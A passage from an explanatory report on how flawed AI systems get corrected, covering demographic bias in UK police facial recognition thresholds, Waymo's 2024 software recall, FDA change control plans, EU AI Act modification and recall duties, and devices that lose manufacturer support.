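At a match threshold of 0.80, false matches were significantly more common for women than for men, for Black and Asian people than for white people, and for people under 42 than for older people. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the share of people the software found now differed by race. It found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. At 0.85 the differences in false matches were not statistically significant, and the software still found 97% of the people it should have found.

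A false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the submitted picture. The National Physical Laboratory therefore estimated whose faces would come up wrongly if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women account for 1% of the arrests but would make up 9% of the top false candidates. White men account for 69% of the arrests but would make up 29% of those candidates.

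The test results may not apply to police work. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp, unlike many security-camera images. The test collection held equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women, while the police database is about 100 times as large and probably contains a much higher share of white men. The laboratory examined finished software, so its results don't show whether the training data is to blame.

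### A threshold raised and lowered again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher match threshold, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The higher threshold reduced the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. The chiefs reversed the order the next month after forces complained of too few leads, although they acknowledged in their documents that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias.

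The figures of 56% and 14% include all possible matches, right or wrong, so they do not show how many correct identifications police lost. The fall was far steeper than the laboratory's results suggested, perhaps because blurred pictures produce lower scores even for the right person. A maker that sets a threshold on clean validation images could also underestimate how many matches it will remove.

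The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold was in use in late 2025. But the Home Office says that at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches for someone who is in the collection. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups were large.

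The correction has been slow. The laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, and ministers heard of the bias that October, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, *Police*, 2026). The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of it only about a week before issuing its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), which called the delay disappointing. The police were also using version 5.5 of the software when version 5.9 was available. The vendor told the trade publication Biometric Update that later versions had much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

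The government instead bought a different algorithm, from the company Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of its test says the algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant difference between groups. Police can change those settings later, however, so another reversal remains possible. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), forces will be able to adopt the algorithm from 2027, almost three years or more after the first findings. The government also plans a watchdog and a requirement for independent bias tests.

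In the meantime, the main safeguard is human review. The Home Office says that trained staff have always checked every possible match, and police reissued their training and guidance as a reminder. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead and a few had relied on matches too heavily, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake.

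CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by a vendor of face comparison software, reports that inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% of them returned at least one possible match. If those searches resemble the earlier ones, police have not gone back to the threshold at which 14% of searches produced matches.

### A recall of self-driving cars

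Under the laws on cars and medical devices, a "recall" can mean a repair as well as a return, so a software update may count as a recall. In February 2024, the driverless taxi company Waymo recalled the software in 444 cars after two of its cars had hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix, a few minutes apart, on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backward at an angle across two lanes. Nobody was hurt.

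Waymo attributed the collisions to its software mispredicting the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck faced different directions. Waymo did not cite training data as a cause in the recall. A dataset could easily lack examples of something as rare as a car traveling backward at an angle, but the error could also have come from how the software represents a towed vehicle.

Waymo began installing the correction on December 20 and finished on January 12, a month before it announced the recall. It could act quickly because it operated all the cars and had a clear record of both collisions, whereas a watchmaker usually doesn't operate the watches it sells or have a clear record of their errors.

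### Rules for changing a model

In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Almarie and colleagues found a median review time of 151 days for AI devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway in 2024. A manufacturer that has corrected a gap may therefore have to wait months before it can send the new model to users.

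A manufacturer can correct a model without a new submission to the FDA if the change follows a predetermined change control plan that the agency has authorized. In the plan, the manufacturer describes which changes it will make and how it will assess them. For example, it might plan to retrain a model each year on images from new scanners, and to release the new version only if sensitivity does not fall in any listed patient group. Congress authorized such plans in 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI devices in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

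Only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 had a plan for later changes, and 15 of those 28 were in radiology. Almarie and colleagues recorded whether each device had a plan but not which changes it allowed, so their count doesn't show how many plans would help a population missing from the training data. The FDA's guidance permits plans that would, and gives the example of retraining on a larger dataset for a particular subgroup. But a manufacturer can name in its plan only the groups it knows about. The changes must also stay within the device's intended use, so a manufacturer generally cannot use a plan to extend a product for adults to children.

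A manufacturer that corrects a medical device to reduce a health risk must report the correction to the FDA within ten working days of starting it, even if it only changes software. US carmakers need no advance approval for an update, but they must notify the road safety regulator within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists.

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law, after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count, much as under an American change control plan. A hospital that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties.

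A provider with reason to believe that its high-risk system breaks the act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell distributors and the organizations that use it. An unrepresentative training set could trigger this duty if it violates Article 10. These rules do not apply yet, and many devices will remain outside them. EU medical device law already requires manufacturers to correct, withdraw or recall products that do not comply.

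### Devices without support

All these corrections require someone to still be maintaining the model. Google promised at least three years of updates for its first Pixel Watch, released in October 2022, and that period ended in October 2025. If a researcher now found that the watch misses falls in a particular group of people, Google could still send out a new fall-detection model, but it is no longer committed to providing updates.

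Most laws on software support deal with security. US law requires makers of connected medical devices to plan how they will fix security vulnerabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will generally require makers of connected products to fix such vulnerabilities for at least five years. Neither law would require a maker to improve a model that works poorly for people with a certain accent, because that is not a security vulnerability.

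Liability law may give manufacturers a stronger reason to correct these models. A new EU directive covers products sold after December 9, 2026, and can make a manufacturer liable for damage caused by its failure to provide a software update that was necessary for safety and within its control. Courts have yet to decide whether a higher error rate in one group would make an update necessary for safety. American carmakers have a clearer duty because they must repair safety defects free of charge for 15 years after a car's first sale.

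If a device's manufacturer has gone out of business, the owner may be unable to correct the model, because many devices accept only software with the manufacturer's digital signature. A hospital could collect the missing data and train a better model, but it could not install that model without the signing key.
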